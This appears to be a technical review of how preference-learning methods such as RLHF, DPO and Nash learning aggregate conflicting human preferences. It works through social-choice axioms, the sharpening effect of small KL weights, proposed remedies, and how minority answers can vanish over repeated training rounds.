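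In this model, each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and the person chooses x over y with probability σ(s × (u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how sharply choices respond to utilities. When s is 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, but picks one worth 0.1 over one worth 0 only 62% of the time. People who barely care choose almost at random, so choices carry some information about how strong preferences are.

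That information can still be too little. Suppose s = 5, a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0, and the rest value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50/50, because the few who want A choose it nearly every time, and their votes balance those of the many who lean slightly the other way. A's average utility is about 0.20 and that of every other answer about 0.08, but A looks no better than the others in the comparisons. If there are many other answers, a method will probably miss A and achieve only about 40% of the possible utility.

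Gölz and colleagues derive bounds for RLHF, DPO and Nash learning, a method that trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies. For large s, the bounds are approximately:

| Method | No limit on divergence from the reference model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least s/2 | at least s/2 |
| Nash learning | s/2 | s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least s, and at most on the order of s² | can grow exponentially with s |

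If developers limit divergence and choose the two answers in each pair in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large even when s is fixed. Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee in this model.

In the example behind the exponential bound, the majority loses to a small minority. Most people like answer C best and A a little, while a tiny minority likes only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how each does against C. The minority's votes can be enough to put B slightly ahead of A. The reference model almost never produces C, and the limit on divergence from it stops training from making C common. Training therefore moves nearly all the probability to B, which hardly anyone wants. High distortion means that average benefit is low, and the people who lose can be the majority.

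This example also requires people to compare answers that the reference model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF could do when the compared answers match the reference model's own output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that RLHF can in that case produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. When the compared answers differ from the reference model's output, the loss in average utility is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a good defence of RLHF as a way to raise average utility, but it offers less reassurance to a group of 5%, because a model can have high average utility while never giving that group what it wants.

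### The axioms that fail

Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should arguably have. Borda count fails several:

- Majority consistency: if more than half of people have the same favourite, it wins.
- Condorcet consistency: if one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, it wins. Such an option is called a Condorcet winner.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options does not depend on a third.
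- Independence of clones: adding near-copies of an option does not change the result.

The colour example violates the first three and also shows how clones can change the winner. Blue wins when green makes up 10% of the compared answers. If the model produces more paraphrases of green and green's share rises to 25%, red wins, although nobody's opinion of any colour has changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this failure especially relevant to language models because they produce many paraphrases. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, which requires developers to decide how to measure closeness.

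In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it fails such basic tests. They point out that each comparison usually gets only one label, so each pair has a single winner in the data, and training on every label is the same as training on the majority label. They prove that, under this condition, the reward model gives the top score to a Condorcet winner if there is one.

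However, the theorem applies to the collected labels, which may not match the wider population's preferences. Suppose that developers pick one of the five colour voters at random for each pair. Blue would beat each rival in a full vote, but here it wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and the colours tie. If real reward models combine single labels from many similar prompts, the result probably moves back toward Borda count.

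Xiao and colleagues call the good result "largely incidental", a side effect of the cost of labelling. They suggest collecting several labels per pair and training on the majority's choice. That gives the Copeland rule, which satisfies both majority and Condorcet consistency.

This may leave a minority worse off. Majority and Condorcet consistency both require the majority's favourite to win, so a rule that satisfies them can be harsher on everyone else. Xiao and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that a 60/40 mixture would be fairer when three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, because a model that always gives the first answer ignores two people.

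Xiao and colleagues extend this idea to a condition called group preference matching, which divides the population into groups with compatible preferences and weights each group's preferred mixture of answers by the group's size. In the colour example, the target is 60% blue and 40% red. Converting the fitted Bradley-Terry scores into probabilities, with β = 1 and a uniform reference model, instead gives 51% red, 38% blue and 11% green. Xiao and colleagues prove that the reward model does not always meet this condition.

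Pairwise shares do not reveal people's favourites. Suppose one person ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Compare them with two people whose rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair of answers splits 50/50 in both cases, but A is nobody's favourite in the first case and one person's favourite in the second, so a developer who has only the shares cannot tell whether anyone likes A best. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to show that Borda count is essentially the only points-based voting rule that can be calculated from pairwise shares. Recording who made each choice would help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of voter and how common each type is.

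### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A different approach is to choose a probability distribution over answers without first scoring each answer. Suppose we draw one answer from each of two distributions and ask a random person which they prefer. A maximal lottery is a distribution that wins at least half of such contests against any other distribution.

This is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. By two votes to one, red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red. No colour is a Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated these preferences, RLHF produced a policy that always named green, while a policy trained toward the maximal lottery named each colour about a third of the time.

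Such cycles may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. But even when some answers form a cycle, one answer may still beat every other answer.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same principle to language models. It trains a policy against other policies, usually current or earlier versions of itself, and makes an answer more probable if people would prefer it to the opponent's answer. Without a KL penalty, the ideal result is a maximal lottery.

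When one answer beats all the others, however, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 100%. In the 70/30 example, A gets everything and B gets nothing, whereas ordinary RLHF with β at 1 and an even reference model would leave B with 30%. A would also get everything if the split were 51/49. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as an advantage of their method, arguing that a model should return whatever most people prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a different goal, alignment in proportion to the population.

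Cycles do not necessarily help a rare preference either. Even if the other answers form a cycle, a maximal lottery gives zero probability to an answer that loses every head-to-head vote, because moving that probability to other answers would improve the lottery. A minority's favourite can benefit only if it beats or ties with at least one other answer.

In practice, Nash learning leaves B some probability, but only because it includes a KL penalty that holds the policy near the reference model. Let P be the share of people who prefer A to B, and τ the penalty's weight. With two answers, the policy's odds of A against B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp((P − 0.5)/τ). If 70% of people prefer A, the reference model gives both answers equal probability, and τ = 0.1, then A gets about 88% and B about 12%.

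## How one training round enlarges a majority

The third premise of the compounding argument is that one round of training overrepresents the majority. The reward model's scores determine which answer ranks higher, but how often the trained policy gives that answer depends on the KL weight β and on what the reference model already tended to write.

### The exponent

In the closed-form solution, the constant Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we divide the probability of A by the probability of B:

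π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Let p be the share of people who prefer A. A well-fitted reward model scores A higher than B by ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this gap into the equation gives

policy's odds of A = reference model's odds of A × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) states the result in this form and shows that it holds for both RLHF and DPO.

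If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a 70/30 split stays 70/30 at β = 1, as in the earlier example. A smaller β raises the odds to a higher power. With an 80/20 split and β = 0.1, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 4 to the power of 10, or about a million to one. The table shows how often the policy would give B with the same reference model.

| People who prefer B | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
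|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% |
| 45% | 45% | 40% | 12% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 5% | 0.3% | 1 in 6 trillion |

Rare preferences lose by far the most. At β = 0.1, a 49% minority keeps most of its share, while a 5% minority's answer almost disappears. At β = 0.01, even the 49% minority would see its answer only about 2% of the time. Above β = 1, the effect reverses, and a minority gets more than its share.

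The same exponent applies to more than two answers, provided that the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues show that in this case

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (share of people who like y best)^(1/β)

In a survey example on income inequality, the leading policy has 55% support. If the reference model gives all four policies equal probability and β = 0.1, a language model would recommend the leading policy 99.996% of the time. The other three policies, which have 45% support between them, would together appear about once in 23,000 answers.

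Researchers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from this closed form. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the KL penalty as a guarantee against mode collapse (the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few answers), because training never reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that collapse is the correct solution to the objective when β is small, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. A better optimiser would only get closer to that solution. The two results are compatible, but the guarantee is of little use to someone who prefers B, because it still holds when the probability of B is one in six trillion.

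### Why developers choose a small β

Slocum and colleagues' usual range for β, 0.01 to 0.1, makes more sense when the reference model is poor, though it looks dangerously low in the table above. Suppose the reference model writes a good answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 99% of the time, and 70% of annotators prefer the good answer. Training at β = 1 raises the good answer's share only to 2.3%. Training at β = 0.1 raises it to 98%, the kind of improvement developers want from fine-tuning.

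*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives a similar trade-off for planning tasks. A KL penalty preserves some of the original model's diversity but lowers training accuracy, and it can hold back learning if the original model is weak.

Raising β also hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports tests of six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with half a billion parameters. At β = 0.3, the model kept its original diversity on a task called PantryPlan and solved 83% of problems in at least one of eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, it solved only 21% at the same setting, compared with 82% for a method that replayed correct solutions from earlier in training. A computer could check the answers to these tasks, so they involve no disagreement between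 people, but the results show why a developer might hesitate to raise β.

### How close real training comes to the formula

Chen, Malladi and colleagues used ranking accuracy to measure how far real models are from the result of perfect optimisation. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a model gives the majority's answer at least as much probability as the other answer. For four public models, they also calculated the accuracy that perfect optimisation would have produced over a range of β values.

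The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 ranked 40% of pairs correctly, against a median of 99% under perfect training. Length explains part of the gap, because a longer answer usually has a lower probability whatever its quality. With length corrected for, the figures were 53% and 97%. Across the four models and both measures, the gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

The researchers then ran DPO themselves, training the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. When the model performed best on held-out data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings. Training had mostly widened the gap between answers that the model already ranked correctly.

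Reversals are so rare because the loss may have to fall very far before the ranking changes. Let c be the logarithm of the reference model's odds in favour of the less popular answer. DPO ranks the pair correctly only when its loss on that pair is at most −ln σ(βc), where σ is the Bradley-Terry function from the previous section. The loss starts at ln 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, it has to fall to 0.47 if c is 5, but to 0.007 if c is 50, and c can be that large when the answers are long.

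Incomplete training therefore protects B mainly where the reference model already favoured B. The same experiments suggest that DPO makes B even less likely where the reference model favoured A.

Very small models can come closer to the limit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with policies that choose each token (a word or word fragment) based only on the previous one, with a reward that depends only on whether the output is valid. At β = 0.02, across eight random starting models, 99.6% of outputs became valid, but the policies' entropy fell close to zero. They also ended up about twice as far from the target distribution as the best policy of the same kind. Imperfect optimisation therefore does not always preserve variety.

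The formula also assumes that the true share p can be recovered from the data. This may not hold when each comparison has only one label, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues warn against mistaking one person's choice for a unanimous preference in the population.

### Preference collapse and the reference model's bias

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* introduced the term "preference collapse" in 2024 for the near-total loss of minority preferences. According to the paper, this can happen even when the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly, because the trained policy matches those preferences only if the KL penalty weight β is 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability.

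Suppose that β is 1, 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B. If the reference model gives A 90% of the time, training raises that to about 95%. If it instead gives B 90% of the time, the trained policy still gives B 79% of the time. The reference model can therefore favour a minority, so the third premise does not always hold. But a small β makes such protection rare. At β = 0.1, the reference model would have to give B about 99.95% of the time for B to keep its 30% share.

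When people are evenly divided between two answers, the answers earn equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that such answers keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, however small β is. They propose raising the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely writes, until all good answers are equally probable. This restores variety, but it doesn't make the probabilities match the shares of people who prefer each answer.

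The 2024 study looked for collapse in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and in OPT-1.3B, an older, smaller open model. For each prompt, the researchers generated two answers and calculated the probability of one relative to the other. The reference models' relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which passes these extreme probabilities on to the policy.

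The researchers suspect that differences in length partly explain the lopsided odds between texts, which makes the result weaker evidence about minority views. A model can express the same opinion in many ways, so it may rarely produce a particular long text and still express that opinion often. A separate test would be needed to show whether the odds between opinions are also lopsided.

### DPO on conflicting opinions

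*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such a test. The researchers used the United States, Pakistan and South Africa results from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions on global issues. They used GPT-3.5 to rephrase each question as small talk and write a reply for every possible opinion. For each comparison, they drew the preferred reply in proportion to the survey results and picked the rejected reply at random from the other opinions.

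They first trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and Pythia to imitate the preferred replies, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then applied DPO with β = 0.1 and tracked the reward margin:

margin = β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

A positive margin means training has made the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The margin rose during training when the chosen reply expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling when the chosen reply expressed the least common one.

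The margins alone cannot show that DPO fails minorities, although Yao and colleagues see them as evidence that it does. For any two replies, the margin of A over B is the negative of the margin of B over A, so they cannot both be positive. In the 70/30 example, a perfect fit gives A a margin of 0.85 and B a margin of −0.85. B's margin is negative because the model has a single ranking, and it would be negative even if the model gave B its full 30%.

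The opinions that the models later expressed are better evidence. Yao and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance to measure how far these opinions were from the survey results. The distance is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The last column shows results for their own method, group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO).

| Model and country | After SFT | After DPO | After GDPO |
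|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved both models further from the population's opinions in all three countries. The exponent formula predicts this kind of drift. On one question about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% of people said it was doing a "somewhat good job" and 8% a "very bad job", a ratio of 7 to 1. If the model after SFT matched those shares, perfect optimisation at β = 0.1 would raise the ratio to the power of 11, making it about two billion to one.

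This is the most direct support for the third premise, although the models are small and a language model wrote the replies. People's real opinions determined the proportions, but nobody compared the texts.

### Remedies that change the objective

Preference-matching regularisation, which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes, removes the reference model from the objective. Training maximises the average of

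r(x, y) − log π(y | x)

over the policy's own answers. The second term averages out to the policy's entropy, so the objective rewards variety as well as high scores. The optimum is

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (sum of exp(r(x, y′)) over all answers y′)

In the 70/30 example, this gives A 70% and B 30% whatever the original model preferred. To find the extra term, the researchers asked which functions R(π) would make this distribution the optimum. R must satisfy the differential equation πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, whose solutions are −log π plus terms that don't affect the optimum.

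In practice, the plain version produced poor text. Most of the enormous number of possible texts are nonsense, but the reward model may still give them moderate scores. Without a reference model to rule them out, they can together take up much of the probability. One trained model repeated the word "thank" over and over. Perplexity, which is usually low for natural text, was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF.

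The researchers therefore applied the new term only to answers whose probability under the reference model reached a threshold, and kept an ordinary KL penalty with a weight of 1 for the rest. They measured success by the average KL divergence between the policy's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of answers. For Llama 2 at β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 at β = 0.1 and from 1.17 to 0.89 at β = 1.

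At β = 0.1, a perfect match would reproduce the sharpened preferences from the table above, because the researchers divided the reward model's scores by β before making the comparison. They defend the division as a way to correct badly scaled scores. The improvement at β = 1 is better evidence of matching the original preferences, but output became less varied, with Llama 2's entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79. The threshold also creates a problem for rare preferences, because answers a minority likes fall under the ordinary penalty if the reference model seldom writes them.

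Soft Preference Learning, from Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but splits the KL penalty into two parts. The divergence equals the cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), which is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's answers, minus the policy's entropy H(π). Giving each part its own weight produces the objective

average reward + τ × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

Here τ controls variety and β controls loyalty to the reference model. With two answers, the optimum is

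policy's odds of A = (reference model's odds of A)^(β/τ) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ)

Setting τ equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. Setting τ to 1 leaves the population's odds unchanged, and a small β then weakens the reference model's bias. If the reference model gives A odds of 99 to 1 and people prefer A by 70 to 30, then τ = 1 and β = 0.1 give A a probability of about 79%. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 would give A odds of more than 400,000 to 1.

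The method works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, and a single odd token can spoil the rest of a text. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with β = 0.1 and values of τ from 0.1 to 1.1. They plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, and their method gave a better trade-off than ordinary temperature in all nine combinations.

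In another test, the researchers let models attempt hard school maths problems 128 times each. Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10%, although DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Models trained with a higher τ also had more realistic confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. These results show that the method increases variety with modest drawbacks, but they are weaker evidence that each group's view appears in proportion to its size, as the formula implies it should at τ = 1.

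GDPO, the method in the last column of the table, treats an answer as the product of two steps. The model first chooses a belief b, such as "very bad job", and then writes a reply that expresses it:

π(y | x) = sum over b of π(b | x) × π(y | b, x)

Training minimises the sum of three terms:

KL divergence between the model's beliefs and the group's − log π(b | x) + DPO loss given the belief b

The first term fits the proportions of beliefs to the survey, and the second teaches the model to write the belief out. The third compares replies only after fixing the belief, so people who hold different beliefs no longer push the same score both up and down. Reward margins rose for both majority and minority opinions. On the climate question, a GPT-2 model trained this way answered "very bad job", the view that 8% held, though one sample is little evidence of how often it would do so.

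GDPO also came closest to the real distribution of star ratings when Yao and colleagues trained the models on Amazon film reviews. In the survey experiments, however, GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of Pythia's replies expressed the belief the model had chosen, so a model can choose the right mix of opinions and still fail to express them.

Unlike ordinary preference training, the method requires developers to know which beliefs lie behind the answers and how common each one is, and to train a separate model for each group. When Yao and colleagues trained on the third term alone, the proportions improved little. Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right distribution directly, which is impossible if developers have only anonymous comparisons.

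### When sharpening helps

The main argument against exact proportionality is that some votes for B are mistakes. If everyone really prefers A but annotators pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, a proportional policy will give the worse answer 20% of the time. A policy trained with β = 0.1 will give it about once in a million answers. In this case, sharpening works like a majority vote that cancels out individual errors.

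Slocum and colleagues found some support for this in their own method. It worked best with τ somewhere between β and 1, and quality fell as they raised τ further. They suggest that noise in the data may be the cause, since annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons and researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

Some random variation is worth keeping, however. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms between which people have no strong preference. If 55% happen to choose one word, a policy with β = 0.1 and an even reference model will use it 88% of the time, and at β = 0.01 it will almost never use the other. The people who chose the other word made no mistake, and losing it makes the model's writing more repetitive.

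Mild sharpening can correct for noise without erasing a minority. Take the earlier example in which 5% of annotators prefer B and everyone errs one time in ten, so that B gets 14% of the votes. With a reference model that favors neither answer, β = 1 gives B nearly three times its true share, and β of about 0.62 brings it down to 5%. For a true minority of 30% with the same error rate, a β of about 0.78 restores the true share. At β = 0.1, the model would give the 5% minority's answer about once in 77 million times, far less often than correcting for errors requires.

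Developers need repeated judgments to calculate the right value, and few datasets contain them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* suggests matching people's preferences only on prompts that have no single correct answer, but someone must still decide which prompts those are.

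## When the effect accumulates over rounds

The fourth premise of the compounding argument is that each round builds on the result of the last. A short calculation with two answers shows when this makes the loss grow.

### A recursion for two answers

Under the one-round formula, training adds η × ln(p/(1 − p)) to the reference model's log-odds of A, where p is the share of people who prefer A and η = 1/β.

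The reference model may itself change between rounds. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues blend the current policy with a fixed reference. They raise the policy's probabilities to the power α and the fixed reference's to the power 1 − α, multiply the two, and rescale the result to sum to one. The blend's log-odds are then a weighted average of the two models' log-odds, which gives

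new log-odds = α × old log-odds + (1 − α) × fixed reference's log-odds + η × ln(p/(1 − p))

Suppose 70% of people prefer A, η is 1, and the first model and the fixed reference both give A and B equal probability. The last term is then 0.85 in every round. The table shows how often the policy gives B.

| Refresh share | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
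| α = 0.5 | 30% | 21.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 30% | 16.7% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| α = 1 | 30% | 15.5% | 1.4% | 0.02% | 0% |

With a fixed reference, every round adds 0.85 to the same starting point, so the minority option B stays at 30% however many rounds are run. With α = 1, each round adds another 0.85 to the previous round's result, and B's probability tends to zero.

When α is between 0 and 1, part of each round's gain carries over and the rest fades. The log-odds settle at the fixed reference's log-odds plus η × ln(p/(1 − p)) / (1 − α). A single round with a KL weight of β × (1 − α) would end at the same point. For example, a developer who trains gently, at β = 1, but refreshes the reference with α = 0.9 will eventually get the same policy as one who trains once at β = 0.1.

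Rarer preferences disappear faster. If 5% of people prefer B, its probability after five rounds at α = 1 is about one in 2.5 million. The odds stay the same only if people are evenly split. Even a 49% minority eventually loses, though B takes about 100 rounds to fall below 2%.

At α = 1, the total effect depends on the sum of the updates, not the number of rounds. Ten rounds at β = 10 have the same effect as one at β = 1 and would leave B with 30%. Many rounds of small updates can therefore reduce B's share less than one round with a large update.

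The recursion assumes that training reaches its optimum and that the reward model recovers the 70/30 split each time. DPO runs often stop well short of the optimum, as the previous section described, so actual drift may be slower than in the table.

### Does a fixed reference really stop the loop?

If the reference is fixed and there are only two answers, the model doesn't drift just because people in each round compare answers that the latest model wrote. However often A and B come up for comparison, 70% of people still choose A, so the score gap is still 0.85.

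The same holds for any number of answers if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which one score per answer explains all the comparisons. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) studies a procedure in which each round optimizes the policy against the previous round's model, with a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the first round gives the ordinary RLHF solution, and later rounds leave it unchanged because the opponent's strength affects every candidate answer equally and cancels out.

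If preferences are slightly cyclic, the second round changes the policy. Koriyama and Liang prove that the main correction is complete by then and further rounds make only smaller adjustments. The result is an approximation for preferences close to a single ranking and may fail when cycles are strong.

OpenAI's practice of restarting post-training from a pre-trained base resembles α = 0, provided that the reference also comes from that base and not from the last released model. By contrast, Chen and colleagues point to methods that refresh the reference during training to stabilise updates, which widely used open-source tools now support. Results can also carry over through the training data, as well as through the reference.

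### Retraining on selected outputs

A developer can let people pick their favourite outputs and train the next model to imitate the picks, without a reward model or KL penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures, which can then train later models.

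In their analysis, the model produces K candidates and a person picks one, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. When K is very large, the picks have a simple distribution:

new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x))

After t rounds, the exponential has multiplied the original probability t times, so the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x)), where p₀ is the first model. Ordinary RLHF gives a distribution proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β). The two distributions are the same when β = 1/t. Five rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one round of RLHF at β = 0.2, and 100 rounds correspond to β = 0.01, the bottom of the range that Slocum and colleagues call usual.

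For A and B, this is the recursion with α = 1 and η = 1. B falls to 1.4% after five rounds, even without an aggressive setting or a reward model. The model's previous distribution carries over into each round simply because the model learns from its own outputs.

Smaller candidate pools slow the loss. If people choose between only two outputs, many pairs contain two As or two Bs, and the choice then changes nothing. Starting from equal probabilities, B falls to 40% after one round instead of 30%, and to about 10% after five. Once B is rare, it loses about 40% of its remaining share each round, compared with 57% for a very large pool. Ferbach and colleagues prove that for any pool size K above one, all the probability eventually moves to the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce.

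Their theorem, like Falahati and colleagues' analysis, assumes that each new model reproduces the selected outputs exactly. It also assumes that all selectors share one reward function, but the outcome can differ when groups with different preferences do the selecting. In practice, the relevant majority is the majority of the selectors. Ferbach and colleagues note that one dataset of rated images relied on a group that, according to the dataset's documentation, lacked diversity and was mostly from rich, Western countries.

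### What real data change

Many training sets mix selected outputs with text or images that people made. Let s be the share of selected outputs in the mixture. Then

B's new share = (1 − s) × B's share of the real data + s × B's share of the selected outputs

The first term does not depend on the model, so B's share can never fall below it. Suppose B makes up 30% of the real data and people choose from very large pools, with the same 70/30 preferences as before. If half of the training data are real, B's share settles at about 20%. If only a tenth are real, it settles at about 5%, and its guaranteed minimum is 3%.

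A fixed reference with the same nominal weight protects B far less than real data does. If the reference gives B 30% and α is 0.9, the recursion ends with B at about one in 11,000. Blending in the reference multiplies probabilities, so a strong enough preference term can make B arbitrarily rare. Real data adds examples of B to the training set, and the next model learns from them no matter how many people voted for A.

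This protection depends on B being present in the real data, and it does not restore B's full 30%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when the first model matches the real data, the average of exp(r) stays above its initial value in later rounds, so the mixture still shifts toward what selectors like. In their image experiments, adding real images kept the ten image classes about equally common, while training only on selected outputs made some classes dominate.

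They can also bound how far the model drifts from the real data, measured by KL divergence, but only when the ratio of selected to real data is below 1/(K − 1). With four candidates, selected outputs must make up less than a quarter of the mixture. The formula above for the minimum share doesn't have this restriction.

People's tastes may change as well. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. If training uses only selected outputs, any answer that starts out common enough in the model's outputs and popular enough with users can take over completely. That answer may not be the one most people would have chosen at first. If the 30% come to like A, the model may end up matching their preferences, but only because it has changed them.

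Wei and colleagues show that, with enough reference data in every round, the model and its users settle on the same stable state wherever they started. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for two models that train on each other's outputs, as long as both keep using a sufficient share of real data. Neither result establishes that B does well in the stable state.

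### More than two answers

When there are many answers and preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, it matters which answers people compare. Chen and colleagues study this case mainly through identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that works with win rates instead of Bradley-Terry scores. An answer's win rate is the average share of people who prefer it to an answer drawn from the comparison pool. A fraction λ of that pool comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. For any two answers i and j, one round of IPO gives

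policy's odds of i against j = reference's odds × exp(η × (win rate of i − win rate of j))

The reference is the same blend as before, with refresh share α.

The same value of η has different effects in IPO and DPO. In the 70/30 example, A's win rate is always 0.2 above B's, whatever the comparison pool, so IPO with η = 1 adds only 0.2 to the log-odds and leaves B with 45%. Reducing B to 30% requires an η of about 4.2. IPO also limits the effect of unanimous preferences, because win rates cannot differ by more than 1, while a Bradley-Terry score gap has no upper limit.

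#### Cycles

In the earlier example, the votes of Ana, Bob and Carla put red above blue, blue above green and green above red, each by two to one. If the current model mostly answers red, people mostly compare other colours with red. Green beats red, so it becomes more common. Blue then gains because it beats green, and red gains again because it beats blue. The model may keep cycling through the colours without ever settling on one.

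Chen and colleagues work out when it does. Let a be the amount by which each winning share exceeds one half, which is 1/6 here. With an even reference and an even fixed source of answers, giving each colour one third of the probability is a possible resting point, but it is unstable if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

Suppose all comparisons are on-policy, so λ = 1. With a fixed reference, the instability starts when η exceeds about 10.4. At α = 0.9, it starts at about 4.5. If the current model replaces the reference every round, any positive η causes it. In the DPO version, the thresholds are a quarter as high, so oscillation is possible at η = 2.6 even with a fixed reference.

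An oscillating model favours each colour in some rounds and not in others. Users talk to one version of a model at a time, so someone whose favourite is currently out of favour gains little from its return several rounds later, even though the average across rounds may look fair.

#### When the policy settles

Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges to a single distribution, whatever its starting point, if

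α + (ηλ/2) × ‖P − ½‖ < 1

P is a table giving, for each pair of answers, the share that prefers one to the other. The double bars stand for the spectral norm, which measures how far the table as a whole is from an even split. The theorem holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones. Developers can satisfy the condition by keeping more of the fixed reference, weakening the updates or taking more of the compared answers from a fixed source.

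The condition is conservative. For the three colours, the norm is about 0.29, so with a fixed reference and λ = 1 the theorem guarantees convergence up to η = 6.9. Oscillation is proved only above 10.4, and neither result covers the range between. The norm can grow with the number of answers, up to half of that number minus one. A language model has a vast number of possible answers, so the guarantee may require updates too weak to be useful unless most pairs are close to tied.

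#### When one answer takes over

The collapse theorem concerns preferences with a clear order. Each answer must do at least as well as the next one against every opponent, and strictly better against at least one. If α = 1, the top answer's probability tends to 100%. If α is below 1, its probability eventually stays above

1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ / (2(1 − α))) − 1)

δ is (1 − λ) times the smallest gap between adjacent answers when all answers are ranked by their average win rate against the fixed source. For a given δ, as ηλ/(1 − α) grows, one answer's minimum share approaches 100%, leaving almost nothing for the others combined.

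The bound can be very loose. In the 70/30 example with η = 10, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the theorem guarantees A a probability of at least 91%. Direct calculation shows that the update adds 2 to the log-odds each round and ends at log-odds of 20, which leaves B with a probability of about one in 485 million.

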